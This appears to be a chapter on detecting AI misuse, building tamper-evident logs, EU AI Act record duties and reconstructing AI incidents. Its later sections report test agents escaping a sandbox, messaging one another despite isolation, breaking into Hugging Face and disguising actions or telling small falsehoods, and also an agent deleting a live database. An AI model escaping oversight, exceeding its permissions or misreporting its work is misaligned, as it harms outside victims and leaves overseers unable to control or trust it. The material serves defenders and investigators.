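### An espionage campaign in the request logs

Companies that sell access to models can look for patterns across far more users than the invented company has. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic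 confirmed that a handful of the attacks succeeded.

Each request looked like legitimate technical work, and the operators had told Claude they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. Their sustained activity eventually exposed them. Over the next ten days, investigators mapped the operation, banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic then improved its detection software and began working on ways to spot autonomous attacks sooner.

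Anthropic estimates from request records that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. At peak times, several requests arrived each second. The model also received far more data than it produced, which suggests that it was sorting stolen material rather than explaining things to a reader. These patterns are good evidence of automation, but they don't establish a percentage because Anthropic doesn't explain in the report how it counted units of work.

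People did more of the work than the headline figure might suggest. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that people did the hardest part, which was building the software that directed Claude. They also had to review Claude's results between stages because some findings were exaggerated or false. Klein estimated that without Claude, the same work would have needed a team of about ten people.

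Other security experts objected that they could not check the report. The researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the attackers' tools and computers. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations use these traces to find out whether the same group has attacked them. Beaumont added that defenders could already detect the techniques the report described. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in.

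Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it. A company like the invented wholesaler would not be among them. An academic quoted by Live Science thought that some details seemed credible, such as the small number of successful intrusions. He or she also saw cause for concern even if Anthropic had overstated the autonomy. The public evidence supports that more modest conclusion better than it supports the exact figures.

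### One copier behind thousands of accounts

Misuse is even harder to see in a single request when a competitor distills a model without permission. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and developers often do it with their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities this way, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

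That is an average of only about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt asks for careful data analysis and would be harmless from an ordinary user. The signs appeared when investigators compared accounts:

- Variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.
- Groups of accounts shared payment methods and sent their traffic at coordinated times.
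- Network addresses and other details of the requests connected accounts with each other, and in some cases with particular researchers.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign, the largest of the three, while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

In response, Anthropic built software to recognise such patterns across accounts and shared technical indicators with other developers, cloud companies and authorities. It also tightened identity checks for the kinds of account the copiers had used most, including education and start-up accounts. Banning individual accounts had achieved little because new ones replaced them. Anthropic says it identified the developers with "high confidence", in some cases with supporting evidence from other companies, but did not publish the underlying records.

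The invented company can use the same method on a small scale. Ten improper refunds to ten different shops look unrelated until somebody notices that they all went to one bank account.

### The reports of autumn 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. This is more than nine times the February total for three developers. When Anthropic banned one group of almost 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second group. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them together. It can also require users to verify their identity, and bans those who don't.

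The report partly addresses the earlier criticism. It lists internet domains and other indicators for some cases and, according to WDBO, includes samples of the malicious code and prompts.

One case involves a network of more than 20 dating apps that advertised real people. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found over 4,700 invented personas run by Claude talking to at least 25,000 people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play and revealed neither the deception nor the charges to users. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI developers whose models the operators had used.

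In another case, criminals stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A company that buys access to a model can watch for this by comparing the provider's usage figures with its own traces. If the provider counts 130,000 calls on a day when the company's traces contain 120,000, somebody else may be using the key.

OpenAI also found a campaign to copy its models. In *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, OpenAI dates the earliest activity to the first week of July and says the operators did not reach any database or stored conversations. It linked more than 15,000 accounts to the campaign, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot AI for part of the campaign, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption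 bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for this.

In October, OpenAI also banned accounts linked to Russian and Iranian propaganda campaigns, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. In November, Google wrote in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) that attackers were shifting to autonomous attacks.

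All these accounts come from the providers, which choose the cases they publish. Anthropic calls its September cases notable and novel rather than typical. Each provider also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) explains that attackers combine AI with websites and social media accounts, and may use different models for different tasks. The reports therefore show what this monitoring can detect, but not how much misuse it misses.

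### What monitoring exposes

Recording everything has a serious drawback because a full log makes a second copy of the prompts, company data and access keys that an agent system handles. ASD's ACSC warns that agent systems attract attackers because they bring all of these together in one place.

Monitoring for misuse inevitably means looking at innocent people's work, and the September report shows how much a provider can see. Anthropic found that some Chinese developers had been passing their own users' requests to Claude, apparently without telling them. The requests contained names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords, so Anthropic's systems held the data of people who had never chosen to deal with the company. Anthropic separately examined 30 days of activity it associated with "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary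 civilian science.

Anthropic argues that providers need to keep some records. In biology, for example, the same request may come from someone developing a medicine or a poison, and the provider can tell which only by looking at who is asking and what else they have done. The copying cases support this, because no single request would have revealed them. But much of the evidence in those cases was about payments, timing and network addresses, which a provider can keep without storing every conversation in full. How much text providers should keep, and for how long, is therefore still an open question.

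Redaction, which means removing sensitive details before the software writes the log, reduces the risk but is never complete. If 2,000 of the invented company's daily tickets contain a phone or card number and the software finds 98% of them, 40 numbers a day still reach the log. Redaction can also destroy evidence, such as the bank account that received ten improper refunds. Code numbers, like those used for customers' names in the training records, avoid this problem. If each account always has the same code, staff can see that ten refunds went to one account without seeing which account it is.

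The company can also restrict who reads the text. A clerk who receives an alert could start with the spans, which show the amount, the rule and the delivery record, and open the text of that one ticket only if still unsure. Access to anything more could require a colleague's approval and expire after an hour, as with the model's weights. The system should record each time someone reads the text.

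Reducing false alerts also protects privacy. If the clerk opens every flagged ticket, the detector that raises 104 alerts a day exposes the tickets of about 100 honest customers daily, compared with two or three for the detector that examines only refund tickets.

Aggregate analysis lets staff look for misuse without reading tickets. Software counts refunds by hour, product or retrieved document, and staff see only the totals. Large changes show up quickly, but small ones take longer. If the company issues an average of 240 refunds a day and they occur independently, the daily total typically varies by about 15, the square root of 240, so ten extra refunds a day don't stand out. Over 30 days they add up to 300, against a typical variation of about 85, which is hard to explain by chance. But the calculation fails when refunds aren't independent. One late lorry could entitle 60 shops to refunds,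 and somebody would have to open a few of the tickets to tell this from an attack.

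## Keeping records that will stand as evidence

The invented company's staff can usually explain a refund by opening its trace, because they trust the colleagues who run the logging system. A customer who disputes the refund has no reason to trust them. The customer cannot tell whether the company changed an entry, deleted an unfavourable one or wrote the whole trace just before presenting it.

### From a useful log to a convincing record

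Engineers can work with a log that covers one ticket in a hundred or whose clock runs a minute slow, but a judge or regulator needs to know which program wrote each entry, when, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether any entries are missing.

ASD's ACSC recommends that agents and the services they call use mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides prove their identity, so that neither can later deny a call. But TLS doesn't sign each request, so an outsider has no signature to check months later. The invented company's refund tool should therefore also sign each log entry with its own key.

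Somebody must also be able to explain how the system produced the record. Saul recommends a named human owner for every service account and key that an AI system uses. US federal courts accept a matching hash as evidence that a copy of electronic data is faithful, if a qualified person certifies it.

### A chain of hashes

As with the training data, someone who can edit an entry can also replace a hash stored beside it. In a hash chain, the logging program computes each hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

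*h*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry. The table shows four entries from the $38 refund to customer 18204. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters, but real ones usually have 64.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Stored hash | Hash if entry 2 read $48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account read | 0000 | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | Refund of $38 issued | a41f | 7c09 | e2b6 |
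| 3 | Email sent | 7c09 | 15d8 | 90ac |
| 4 | Ticket closed | 15d8 | b3e2 | 4f71 |

Suppose an employee changes $38 to $48 to cover up a missing $10. An auditor who recomputes the hash of entry 2 gets e2b6, which doesn't match the stored 7c09. If the employee replaces that hash as well, entry 3 fails the check, because the program computed 15d8 from 7c09. Removing entry 2 or inserting a new entry after it would cause a similar mismatch.

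To hide the change, the employee has to recompute every hash from entry 2 to the end of the log. An ordinary computer can do this for a day's 80,000 tool calls in about a second. The new chain is internally consistent, and the only sign of the change is that it ends in 4f71 instead of b3e2. The auditor can notice this only if someone kept a copy of b3e2 where the employee couldn't change it.

### A checkpoint outside the company's control

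Every hour, the company can send the latest hash, called a checkpoint, to an outsider such as an auditor or a public log. If the company later presents a chain with a different hash for that hour, the mismatch shows that somebody rewrote the chain. A checkpoint also helps to date entries, because everything it covers must have existed by the time the outsider received it. A year of hourly checkpoints, at 32 bytes each, takes up 280 kilobytes and contains no readable information about customers.

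Storing the checkpoint under a second administrator, as the company does with the hashes of its training data, protects it against one dishonest employee. A customer who suspects the company itself won't be persuaded by this arrangement, since both administrators work there. An intruder with enough access might also reach both systems.

Anyone who controls the log can still rewrite or delete the entries made since the last checkpoint. That is up to about 3,300 tool calls with hourly checkpoints, or about 56 with one every minute. The company could also keep two versions of the log and show them to different outsiders, so the people who receive checkpoints should compare the ones they were given.

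A checkpoint reveals a change but can't restore the original, which takes a full copy held elsewhere.

### Proving that one call is in the log

A customer may want proof that a particular refund is in the log. With a simple chain, the company would have to supply every later entry up to the next checkpoint, or at least a hash of each. If it sends one checkpoint a day, that could mean tens of thousands of entries about other customers.

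A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The program hashes each of the day's 80,000 tool calls separately. It then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 40,000, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. The company sends the root to the outsider as the checkpoint.

For the four-entry example, the company can prove that entry 2 is in the log by supplying the entry, the hash of entry 1 and the joint hash of entries 3 and 4. The customer combines them and checks the result against the root. A larger tree needs one extra hash for each level. Since

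2¹⁶ = 65,536 < 80,000 ≤ 131,072 = 2¹⁷

a day's tree has 17 levels of pairing, and a proof takes at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. The customer learns nothing readable about anyone else's refund. Sigstore's public log of signatures, which the section on outside models described, uses the same structure.

### Events that never reached the log

Hash chains and Merkle trees protect only what a program has written. If the agent issues a refund and no program records it, the chain is still valid. The chain is also valid if the program originally wrote a false entry. Numbering the entries would reveal a deleted entry but not an unrecorded event, because that event never received a number.

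ASD's ACSC warns that tools may act outside the part of a system that operators monitor. The invented company can narrow this gap by making its refund tool pay only after the log returns a receipt with the entry's number and hash. Refunds then stop whenever the log is unavailable. An employee with a bank login could still make a payment without the tool, so the company also needs its nightly comparison with the bank's records.

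### Why a rerun may give a different answer

An outsider who doubts the log can't rely on having the company rerun the model on the same input to see whether it requests the same refund. ASD's ACSC notes that agents can act differently on apparently identical prompts, because models generate text partly at random and because the context or surroundings may have changed.

Turning off random sampling doesn't guarantee that a model will repeat its output. In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the American AI company Thinking Machines, reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was 0, so the model should always have chosen its most likely next token. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs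 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the text depends on that choice.

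A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Thinking Machines found that a server given the same set of requests produces the same outputs. It also found that the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, which many engineers had blamed for the variation, plays no part when a typical model generates an answer. An operator could in principle reproduce an answer by recording the whole batch, but would then have to keep other customers' requests to explain one customer's refund.

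Thinking Machines instead rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the time for 1,000 requests rose about 62%, from 26 seconds to 42. Later that month, the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, reported an average slowdown of about 34% with their own version. The invented company handles fewer than two model calls a second on average, so it can probably tolerate either slowdown.

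Even with this fix, the answer may change if the model runs on a different type of chip or software version. For a rerun to have a fair chance of reproducing the original answer, the company has to save the following for each model call.

| What to save | What could differ without it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights, any adapter, the tokenizer and the template | Staff may load a newer model |
| The complete context, in its exact order | Someone may have edited a document since |
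| Temperature, other settings and the random seed | The software may choose different tokens |
| Chip type, software versions and whether the batch fix was on | Rounding may change |
| The result of every tool call | The customer's account may have changed |
| The model's original output | Nobody can tell whether the rerun matches |

The hashes only identify the right files, so the company also has to keep the files themselves. A company that rents a model can't save everything in the table, because the provider may not disclose its chips and software and may retire the model.

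The original output is the most important of these records. It is direct evidence of what the model requested, while a rerun only tests whether the request was plausible. If the agent requests the refund in 97 of 100 reruns, the log entry is credible. If it requests the refund in none of them, the true rate is probably below 3%. The original request may then have been a rare event, the saved inputs may be incomplete, or someone may have forged the entry.

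The permission checks are easier to test because they run in ordinary code. Given the same request, account data and version of the rules, the checking program should return the same decision every time.

### What a model's stated reasons can prove

A trace may also contain the model's explanation of an action, such as that it requested a refund because the delivery record showed broken jars. If the log is sound, it proves that the model generated that explanation at that point. Staff can check the stated facts against the delivery record. But the explanation doesn't prove that those facts led to the request, because it is also text that the model predicted.

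In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured the gap by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may have different rates. Still, if a planted sentence in a ticket caused a refund, the agent's explanation might mention only the broken jars.

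An agent's stated reasons are much more useful as a warning than as evidence that all is well. ASD's ACSC recommends software that flags differences between what an agent says it will do and what it does. If the invented company's agent writes that it will look up an order and then requests a refund, a clerk should look at the ticket. The same guidance recommends that agents cite the sources of important parts of their answers. Reviewers can use the log to confirm that the agent received the document it cites, but not that the document determined the answer.

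Reruns can provide better evidence about causes. Suppose the agent requests a refund in 90 of 100 reruns of the original ticket, but in only 5 of 100 after staff remove one suspicious sentence. The sentence then clearly affects how this model handles this ticket, whatever explanation the model generates.

### Tying a text to the model that wrote it

Some disputes start with a text that turns up outside the log. A customer might produce an email promising a $500 refund and insist that the company's agent wrote it. If the company keeps a hash of every email the agent sends, it can search for a match. One extra space would change the hash, so the software should standardise spacing before hashing. Staff need the stored text to recognise an edited copy.

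A provider can search its records in the same way and may also find the account that requested the text. But it can search only its own records, and only until it deletes them, so a failed search doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

A watermark puts the evidence in the text itself. In a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), the software uses the preceding text and a secret key to divide all possible next tokens into a "green" group and a "red" group. It makes green tokens slightly more likely, then repeats the division for the next token. A reader sees nothing unusual, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens. If half of all tokens are green at each step, a text of *T* tokens with *G* green ones gets the score

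*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) / √(*T*/4)

A text with 140 green tokens out of 200 scores 5.7. Chance would produce a count that high in fewer than one in ten million texts. A text with 14 green tokens out of 20 has the same share but scores only 1.8, and chance would produce at least that many in about one in 17 texts. A short email is therefore hard to attribute.

Google uses a related method, SynthID, in its Gemini models. It tested the watermark on nearly 20 million answers and found no noticeable drop in users' ratings. Google says detection becomes less reliable when someone thoroughly rewrites or translates a text. Factual answers are also harder to mark, because the software can't vary the wording much without making the answer wrong.

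A basic watermark identifies the system that holds the key, not the user or the occasion. Someone who stole the key could watermark text that the model never generated. Whoever runs an open-weight model controls the software that picks the tokens and can leave the watermark out. The invented company's emails therefore have no watermark unless the company adds one.

The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a way that machines can detect. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, gave providers until December 2, 2026 to comply for systems already on the market before August 2.

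### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's main logging duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Article | Who must act | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life | December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
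| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26 | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report serious incidents to the provider at once | The same dates |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | August 2, 2026 |

The 2027 date covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring. The 2028 date covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

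According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and significant changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The article specifies what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article does not require a hash chain or any other protection against later changes, so a provider could satisfy it with a log that an administrator can edit.

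activeMind.legal's *Article 19* sets a six-month minimum for providers to keep the logs of high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly on personal data, can override both. A system's purpose may also require a longer period. The invented company's support agent is probably not high-risk. If it were, the company would be both provider and deployer because it built the system it uses. Its plan to delete most text after 30 days might then break the six-month rule, even though it keeps the spans for a year.

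When a serious incident occurs, the deployer must tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the provider's deadlines. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after it or the deployer learns of the incident. This limit falls to 10 days if someone has died, and to 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of laws that protect individuals. The provider may send an incomplete report first. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later study of the causes. A provider that wants to install a corrected model should therefore save the old one before replacing it.

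Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement for Annex III* also gives August 2, 2026 as the start date for incident reporting under Article 73, but the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027. Together with the exemption for older systems, this seems to leave the article with little to cover until then. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, described in the next section, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

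Official guidance is late too. The Act set a deadline of August 2, 2025, but the European Commission issued its draft on September 26 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the 2026 amendments.

The amendments also gave the EU's AI Office more power over providers that build both a general-purpose model and the system that uses it. Those providers must report serious incidents with high-risk systems to the Office. The Office can order them to keep all data and documents it needs to assess whether they comply, and can fine them if they refuse.

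### The order to preserve ChatGPT conversations

The duty to keep records can extend to conversations that users have deleted. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023, and its case depends partly on what ChatGPT wrote for users. On May 13, 2025, US Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. The news organisations in the case argued that people who had used ChatGPT to get around a paywall might be especially likely to delete their conversations.

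The order covered free and paid consumer accounts, most of whose users had nothing to do with the case. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose agreements prevented OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy commitments, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on September 26, 2025, but it still had to hold those it had already saved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

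Both sides had a serious argument. Nobody can recover a deleted conversation, and a company accused of wrongdoing should not decide which evidence survives. But users had deleted some of these conversations because they were private, and a thief or an employee might read any stored copy. Preserving a random sample from the start would have exposed fewer people and could have shown how often ChatGPT reproduced articles, but it would have missed most of the rare cases.

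The order to save new conversations lasted 136 days. Under a similar order, the invented company would have had to keep the text of about 1.36 million tickets, most of which it had planned to delete. If it can suspend deletion for one customer, product or period, it can offer a court a narrower set of records, such as the roughly 91 tickets a year involved in a dispute with one shop.

The company can also design its log so that deleting text doesn't break the Merkle tree. It stores each ticket's text separately, together with a random number, and puts only the hash of the two in the tree. When the retention period ends, it deletes the text and the random number but keeps the hash, so outsiders can still verify every other entry. Without the random number, nobody can test guesses about what the ticket contained. The log still proves that the entry existed by a certain time, but the company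 can no longer prove what the customer wrote.

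## Reconstructing an incident

After an incident, investigators use these records to establish what happened, who or what caused it and how far the damage spread. They often have to start while the damage is still growing, and some ways of stopping it destroy the evidence they need.

### The order of work

Suppose a clerk at the invented company finds one morning that the agent issued 35 refunds overnight to shops that had not asked for any. Nobody knows yet whether the cause is planted text, a faulty model version or a stolen credential.

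| Step | What the invented company does |
|---|---|
| 1. Contain | Block the refund tool, but let the agent go on drafting replies for staff to send |
| 2. Preserve | Suspend the deletion of old tickets, and copy the traces, the model version and the documents it read |
| 3. Build a timeline | Start from the 35 payment numbers and follow each trace back |
| 4. Identify the actor | Look for what the 35 refunds share, such as a document, a credential or a software update |
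| 5. Bound the damage | Compare every refund since the first bad one with the orders and the bank's records |
| 6. Notify | Tell the affected shops, any supplier involved and, where the law requires it, the authorities |
| 7. Resume after checks | Remove the cause, try the agent on old tickets, then restore refunds with a lower cap |

Staff should first block the agent's actions, because the hourly cap still lets it issue 20 bad refunds an hour. They should do this before they delete or reinstall anything, because those steps can destroy evidence. Restarting a server erases its memory, and installing last month's model over the current one removes the version that issued the refunds.

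The later steps overlap. If the first bad refund was made three weeks ago, staff have to check about 5,000 refunds instead of the 240 from a single day. They may also have to warn customers before they know the full extent of the damage, so that customers can protect themselves in time.

### When the intruder is the organisation's own agent

In an ordinary incident, responders usually try to remove an outsider. An agent is already inside, with credentials from its operator, and it can take thousands of actions before anyone reads the first alert. Unlike most investigators, the operator's staff can stop the agent, read the text it generated while it worked, and run the same version again. They also have to find every other copy of the model, because those copies may behave the same way.

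In October 2026, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which gives voluntary advice for such cases. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) where most people write AI. Their definition of an SI agent does not require the agent to outperform people, and would cover the invented company's support agent.

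The document defines a control incident as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implied, and they set the limits of a task or keep people in charge of it. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. A near-miss stops short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

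This definition excludes prompt injection. If an agent acts on text an attacker planted, or on a backdoor someone deliberately put in the model, the agencies treat the action as instructed. The Replit agent that deleted a live database against its user's orders would probably count as a control incident, while EchoLeak would not.

A company needs different protections against an agent that exceeds its instructions and one that an outsider has deceived, but this distinction is less useful in the first hours of an incident. The hypothetical company's 35 refunds look the same in the payment log either way, and staff can tell which happened only after reading what was in the agent's context. They should therefore start with the same steps in both cases and preserve the tickets as well as the model.

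The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which originate from an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. One event can be both, but a control incident can also be an unauthorised payment or message that involves no break-in.

| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls; readiness of the organisation and its staff |
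| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; validating and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Collecting, keeping and analysing evidence; stopping unwanted activity |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying government; informing the public |

Much of the advice on preparation repeats familiar principles such as least privilege. The parts specific to agents include limiting communication between agents to intended channels and watching for ways an agent could copy its model's weights or run the model unobserved. The agencies also want operators to write down how they will respond to particular scenarios and to have software that enforces those responses. They advise designers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

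### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Three months before the agencies published this advice, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents got out of the test environment and reached the internet. They then used exposed credentials and software flaws to enter part of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13.

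In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour for METR, which evaluates AI models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that roughly 700 of these joined the attack.

Nobody had directed the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was a control incident for OpenAI, while Hugging Face faced a cybersecurity incident from an unknown source. Each company had evidence the other needed.

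### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and noticed the messages, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

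Sustained activity by the agents then caused a shared software service to fail late on July 4. The next day, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They took the service offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the flaw to the service's developer. Under the definition the agencies later published, this was already a control incident rather than a near-miss.

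OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, and agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8. The responders had closed the flaw they knew about, but the agents kept looking for another. OpenAI's timeline lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses on July 6, after the service had come back online. ASD's ACSC advises operators to prioritize refused attempts like these, and they were a reason to delay resuming the evaluations.

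OpenAI acknowledges that responders saw the agents' messages in June, but that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp their significance at the time. It says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

### Matching two sets of logs

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), published on July 27, is the most detailed account from the victim's side. Investigators recovered 17,613 actions, according to the report's interactive replay, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to 14:14 UTC on July 13. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the report's main findings.

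The investigators matched two sets of logs. The agents had taken over a computing environment outside both companies and used it as a base, and Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while working to stop the intrusion. The other logs came from Hugging Face's own platform, in particular the machines that process datasets.

Comparing the two sets shows more than either could alone:

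| Agents' log | Platform log | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Action present | Matching event | The action reached Hugging Face |
| Action present | No event | The action failed or went elsewhere, or the platform did not record it |
| No action | Event present | The agents' log is incomplete, or somebody else was responsible |

To reconstruct an incident, investigators need the clocks that timestamp the logs to agree. On July 11, the busiest day, the agents took 7,677 actions, or more than five a minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. If one clock ran 90 seconds slow, investigators could confuse an action with any of about eight others.

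A second log also protects investigators from being misled by the first. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to disguise what they were doing because they wrongly believed that the test's scoring software would check how they had found their answers. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small-scale falsehoods. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors see. But even an unaltered log can mislead if an agent causes something other than the recorded command to run. Investigators can detect this by checking the log kept by the system that received the command.

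### Using models to read the evidence

One person spending two minutes on each of the 17,600 actions would need 73 eight-hour days to read them all. Hugging Face used language models instead. It first sent the logs to models hosted by commercial providers, whose safeguards blocked the requests. The logs contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

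The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the work took hours instead of the usual days. The models helped to build the timeline, list the stolen credentials, separate real damage from decoys and decode most of the material that the agents had encrypted. noze reports that a simple log search had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the investigators recovered after decoding.

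Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check such a model before they need it. The company hosts open-weight models and so benefits from this advice, but a defender who depends on one provider's model does risk losing access to it during an incident.

Models can also misread evidence. Wijk and colleagues had over 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, and left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable". They estimate that the work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. Investigators who rely on models should attach the original log entry IDs to every line of the timeline, so that a person can check the important lines against the logs.

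### How the two companies found the link

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, it did not know which model had driven the agents, or even whether the attacker had used an open-weight model or bypassed the safeguards of a hosted one. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity in its research systems. OpenAI traced the activity to ExploitGym and at first saw no connection to Hugging Face. The agents had stored files in an account with an outside service, and OpenAI's responders preserved those files. On July 20, the responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

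Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because its investigators had found that the attacker took them. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes the irony that OpenAI discovered that it was responsible by asking for the credentials to be revoked.

The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because two unrelated attackers can steal the same ones. The storage account and server name made a coincidence very unlikely. OpenAI might have missed the link if its responders had deleted the stored files without saving them first.

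### From who to why

Hugging Face's logs could not show how many agents were involved or which models they ran on. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model that it had trained to be highly persistent, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

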